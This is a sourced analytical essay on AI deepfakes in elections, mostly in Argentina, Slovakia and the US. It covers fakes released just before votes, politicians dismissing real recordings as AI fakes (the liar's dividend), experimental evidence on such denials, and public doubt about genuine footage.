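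The refusals show that many people asked for such pictures, but not that they wanted to deceive anyone or failed to get the pictures elsewhere. Anybody with the skill could run an open model such as Stable Diffusion, with no company to refuse the request. PolitiFact's reporters also easily got Meta's tool to produce images that could support the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio.

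The many fakes made without AI are the better evidence, and they support Kapoor and Narayanan's view. Restrictions on AI tools did not stop people from editing a recorded speech or hiring an actor. The Russian network Storm-1516 circulated a video in which a hired actor falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run. Safeguards may explain why deceivers used little AI, but if AI had been easier to use, it would probably have replaced many of these fakes instead of adding to them.

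However, the argument from demand applies only to claims that people accept or reject according to their politics, such as whether a candidate is corrupt. A voter doesn't need any particular worldview to believe that a candidate has withdrawn or that a trusted leader now supports someone else.

### Fakes just before the vote

The Slovak recording of September 2023 was the more familiar kind of fake, one that accuses a candidate. A voice resembling one of the candidates seemed to discuss how to rig the election, and fact-checkers hurried to verify the audio with only days left before the vote. Richard Kuchta, a disinformation researcher at the group Reset, told Context that the recording was eventually dismissed as fake "but it did a lot of harm". Daepp and colleagues found that deceptive use of A.I. in 2024 fell short of researchers' expectations, but they allow for important exceptions that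 observers considered influential.

The case supports the alarm in that the fake was audio, hard to check and released late. But Kuchta's remark is a judgement, not a measurement of votes. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to know who had heard the recording before voting, whether they believed it and how they would otherwise have voted. Late release makes a fake harder to rebut and also leaves very little time to survey voters before and after they hear it.

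Argentina's 2025 elections were a harder test for the sceptics, because the tools had improved since 2023 and, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, the country still had no law specifically about election disinformation. The first major incident came the night before the Buenos Aires city election of 18 May. A fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party, PRO, had withdrawn its candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and that he supported Manuel Adorni, Milei's spokesman. *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025) reported that libertarian accounts shared it hours before the polls opened. Macri blamed Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, which denied responsibility.

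The newspaper called the clip low-quality, but its makers chose their audience well. PRO supporters were the most likely to follow Macri's advice, and those who believed the video would have thought a vote for Lospennato was wasted.

PRO's lawyers asked for urgent court orders and searches to find out who made the video, according to press reports in OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Macri Sparks Legal Action During Electoral Silence* (2025). Particle News' *Argentina opens two probes into AI deepfakes targeting Taiana and Macri* later noted that an electoral court ordered the video removed and told platforms to preserve their records. Such an order can stop new viewers from seeing a fake, but it does not correct the belief of someone who has already voted. Unlike Milei, his cabinet chief, Guillermo Francos, said that using AI in this way was wrong and that those responsible had to be found,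 according to La Voz de San Justo's *Francos, sobre el video falso de Macri*.

In August, Milei and Adorni themselves shared a doctored video of Governor Axel Kicillof. Adorni added the word "Fin" ("The end"), and Milei treated the clip as a confession, according to La Nación's *Kicillof le contestó a Milei por difundir una fake news sobre él* (2025). Getting a fake seen is usually expensive, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, but a president who reposts one gives it a large audience for free.

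Two more videos circulated before the national legislative election of 26 October. In one, Macri seemed to call for votes for Provincias Unidas, a rival of the alliance his party had since formed with Milei's. The video's makers had used AI to alter one of his 2015 presidential campaign advertisements, according to La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas*. In the other, the Peronist candidate Jorge Taiana appeared to withdraw and recommend a left-wing party. Taiana dismissed it as a poor fake, and the National Electoral Chamber said that the candidates on the ballot had not changed, according to Particle News. Judicial authorities opened investigations into both videos, as OECD's *Argentine Justice Investigates AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Targeting Political Candidates During 2025 Elections* (2025) reports.

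Chequeado's assessment changed considerably after Sohr's remarks in 2023. Chequeado's *Sexto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025) concludes that AI content played a leading role in the election. The people making this content usually started with real footage and altered the words and even the gestures. They invented campaign proposals, withdrawals and endorsements, and some released their videos so close to the vote that there was little time to respond, according to Chequeado's *Reverso 5 panorama anti desinformacion* (2025). The fact-checkers saw similar growth in AI content in Chile, Bolivia and Ecuador.

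The finding seriously weakens the view that AI would remain a minor tool of deception, at least in Argentina. But it is a qualitative judgement that doesn't give AI's share of all false content, so it isn't directly comparable with the ratios from 2024. Chequeado also says that AI contributed to false statements by candidates, a type of disinformation already common in the region, so fabricated videos may simply have replaced fabricated headlines.

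False information also spread by older methods that didn't require AI. Argentina was using a single paper ballot for the first time, and people falsely claimed that polling stations had pens with erasable ink, a claim that had already circulated in Mexico and Peru. After the candidate José Luis Espert resigned, his picture stayed on the ballot, and some posts told voters to say aloud that they were voting for his replacement, Diego Santilli, which could have invalidated their votes. Some of these posts began as jokes.

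*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, a November 2026 paper, cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how much people like a particular candidate. This is a reason to doubt that an accusation like the one in Slovakia changes many votes. It is less reassuring about the Taiana video, because a supporter who believed it could have still liked him but voted for someone else.

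## Real recordings dismissed as fakes

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of passing off a real recording as a fake. A politician gets this benefit only if a damaging recording exists, the public knows that convincing fakes are possible, and the denial persuades or confuses people enough to reduce the harm to him or her.

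The liar's dividend depends on people rejecting something real, so it does not include cases where people believed a fake, such as the false video of Macri on the eve of the Buenos Aires vote. Someone who hears a leaked recording that nobody has examined, and decides to wait, may not be making a mistake. Their uncertainty helps a liar only if the recording is real and the person denying it knows so.

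### Two denials in the Argentine campaign

In the week before the Times article came out, a video circulated that showed Sergio Massa looking exhausted after a campaign event. His critics said he was on drugs, and his supporters replied that the video was a deepfake. According to an article in the Deccan Herald, Massa's campaign confirmed that it was real.

The supporters may have believed what they said. A doctored video that appeared to show Massa using drugs, which BusinessLIVE (2023) also reported, was circulating at about the same time, so it was understandable to suspect a second fake. They may instead have been looking for an excuse. Either way, the claim came from them, not Massa, and his campaign gave up any advantage it had brought him. The campaign had little reason to maintain the claim, since a candidate can look tired near the end of a presidential race without having taken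 drugs.

Massa told the reporters how easy it was to hide behind AI, by which he meant using it to cover up old mistakes and scandals. The clearest possible Argentine example came in October, before the first round. Recordings on social media seemed to capture Carlos Melconian, Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, offering a woman a job in exchange for sex. On 11 October Bullrich told Radio Rivadavia that the recordings were the work of "voices and artificial intelligence", and she attacked Tomás Méndez, who had published them. The Buenos Aires Times could not confirm whether they were genuine and unaltered. Massa, who was running against Bullrich, defended Melconian and called the recordings "all rubbish".

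A few days later the television host Mirtha Legrand asked Melconian whether the recordings were true or false. He replied that he had no regular lawyer and had rarely been involved in politics, according to El Trece (2023). Legrand urged him to defend himself, but Bullrich stepped in. She blamed the government for a smear campaign and said that nobody knew how the recording had come about, a weaker claim than the one she had made on the radio.

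Melconian knew whether he had held such a conversation, so his evasion is some evidence that he had. It isn't proof, because people avoid humiliating questions for many reasons, and an editor can cut a real conversation to make it sound worse. The Times article didn't settle whether the recording was authentic, and no forensic test or court finding published since then appears to have settled it either.

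If the recordings were real and Bullrich knew it, she was trying to collect a liar's dividend. If someone fabricated them, she was telling the truth and Melconian was the victim of a fake. She may also not have known whether they were real. Her denial did not save her campaign, and she finished third eleven days later, though there were many other reasons for that.

### A recording that the experts could not settle

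A corruption case still before the Argentine courts shows how a denial can be useful even if few people believe it. In leaked recordings, a voice said to be that of Diego Spagnuolo, the former head of the national disability agency, mentions alleged bribes worth 3 per cent of the state's purchases of expensive medicines. El Día's *La Justicia ordenó peritar los audios que vinculan a Karina Milei* (Karina Milei is the president's sister) reports that the streaming channel Carnaval broadcast them. Spagnuolo said nothing about the recordings for months. La Nación's *Qué dijo Diego Spagnuolo* reports that he then hired a new lawyer and began saying that someone had manipulated them with AI.

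The defendants wanted the recordings thrown out. A majority of a federal appeals court overturned a judge's ruling and ordered more thorough tests of the recordings' origin and authenticity, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Andis*. The Gendarmerie, a militarised police force, carried out the tests, and its 74-page report entered the case file on 12 November 2026.

Perfil's *Causa ANDIS* (2026) reports that the Gendarmerie's experts could not say whether the voice was Spagnuolo's, or even whether it was a natural human voice. They found no irregularities that pointed to AI but could not conclusively rule it out. They also found signs that someone had re-recorded the audio, along with abrupt breaks and possible cuts. Five specialists from the public prosecutor's office dissented, arguing that there were other ways to compare the voices. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to exclude the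 recordings. Sources in the prosecutor's office said this hardly mattered, because the investigation rests on other evidence.

Most of these problems, such as re-recording, possible cuts and doubts about who had handled the files, would have troubled a court twenty years ago, before generative AI. Experts now also have to rule out the use of AI, and here they couldn't. Spagnuolo's lawyers can use that uncertainty without showing that anyone used AI. As with Melconian, though, the benefit is a liar's dividend only if the recordings are real, and the other evidence in the case may make that benefit very small.

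### Trump and Robinson

Donald Trump made similar denials about material that was much easier to check. In 2023 he claimed that the Lincoln Project, a group of conservatives who oppose him, had used AI to make a montage of his gaffes. PolitiFact found that the clips were real. In August 2024 he said that the crowd at Kamala Harris's Detroit rally was AI-generated, but PolitiFact found that other evidence corroborated the images. Tuquero mentions both claims in her review of the 2024 campaign. Fact-checkers can compare a clip of a public event with the original broadcast, or a photograph with other people's pictures of the same crowd, but a private conversation like the one Melconian may have had usually leaves only one recording.

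In September 2024 CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had posted offensive comments on a pornographic forum. Robinson denied writing them and blamed AI. An expert told the local television station WFMY that what Robinson claimed would be "nearly impossible", Tuquero reports. CNN had dated the comments to between 2008 and 2012, long before today's text generators existed.

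Trump won his election and Robinson lost his by about 15 points, but election results are a poor way to measure the effect of denials, as they are for AI ads. To isolate that effect, researchers have to compare people who hear a denial with similar people who don't.

### Experiments on crying "fake"

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) did this in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, none of whom was still in office or running for it. Some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a text version.

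The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other blamed the politician's opponents and invited supporters to rally round. Afterwards, participants said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

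Two of the five experiments tested both text and video. The table shows how much support changed compared with no response, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. In this kind of research, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Experiment | Type of claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 (2,503 people) | Appeal to uncertainty | +0.19 | No significant change |
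| February 2021 | Blaming opponents | +0.15 | No significant change |
| November 2022 (4,432 people) | Appeal to uncertainty | +0.24 | No significant change |
| November 2022 | Blaming opponents | +0.21 | +0.14 |

For text, the effect is large enough to matter in politics. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim that the story was misinformation. Blaming opponents and appealing to uncertainty both raised support among members of the politician's own party, independents and even supporters of the other party. The researchers had expected blaming opponents to work best on the politician's own party and the appeal to uncertainty to work best on independents.

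Video was much harder to deny, and the tactic worked in only one of four attempts. That success came in the second experiment, an exact repeat of the first. It could mean the tactic was starting to work as people learned about deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22 per cent to 8 per cent between the two experiments. But the repeat also took place just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different survey company to recruit participants. A single success is not enough to choose between these explanations.

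In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a flat denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians may therefore gain little more from calling a true story fake than from simply denying it. Politicians were also dismissing real recordings as fakes before generative AI was widely available. In 2017, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real.

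The reason the claims work is less clear. In the last experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response believed the politician "really said" the words, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief. Some people may support a politician who fights back even if they still think the story is true. In one experiment, adding a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the small gain the claim had produced.

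These results fit the real cases only loosely. Robinson's scandal involved written posts, and he lost badly even though false claims of fakery worked best against text in the experiments. His posts were also far worse than the remarks participants read, and voters had weeks to hear his claim rebutted, while participants answered within minutes of reading the denial. The Melconian and Spagnuolo recordings are audio, which the experiments did not test on its own. A denial might work better against audio than video because audio is harder to check, but that is a guess. The experiments also ended the month ChatGPT appeared, before most people had used a tool that could make fakes.

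### Whether people now doubt real footage

A broader fear is that people will come to doubt all recordings, whether or not politicians encourage them to. Polls have found widespread worry about fakes and disapproval of them, but people who hold these views may still believe genuine recordings. In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of Americans said altered videos and images cause confusion. In the consultants' survey of October 2026, nearly all likely voters objected to AI videos that put words in an opponent's mouth.

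Measuring doubt means showing people real and fake footage and asking which is which. The test must include real footage, because someone who calls everything fake will get every fake right. The consultants' experiment with AI disclaimers came close to this, since some of the videos were real and people trusted the labelled ones less. However, the label gave viewers a reason to be suspicious, so the result does not show what they would have thought without it.

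General trust in the media is a poor substitute. It was already low in the liar's dividend experiments, where 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no response from the politician said they trusted the media. It was not significantly lower among those who saw the politician falsely claim fakery.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined responses to a deepfake posted on X in March 2024, in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians with his deputy chief of operations. People generally distrusted the post, mostly because it conflicted with their politics. The researchers coded 37 per cent of the responses as distrust of the source and 15.1 per cent as support for al-Burhan. Some people thought the recording was real and reinterpreted it to suit their views.

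Those who rejected the recording were right, but their reasons would have led them to reject a genuine one too. This looks more like partisanship than a general loss of trust in recordings, and it suggests that a politician who calls a recording fake will most easily convince loyal supporters. The experiments found a wider effect, at least for scandals reported in text. The Sudanese study can't resolve the difference, because it covers people who chose to reply to one post during a civil war, and the recording was fake.

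Doubt can also hurt politicians who are telling the truth. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed the president of Gabon in good health. The allegation that it was a deepfake helped set off an attempted coup.
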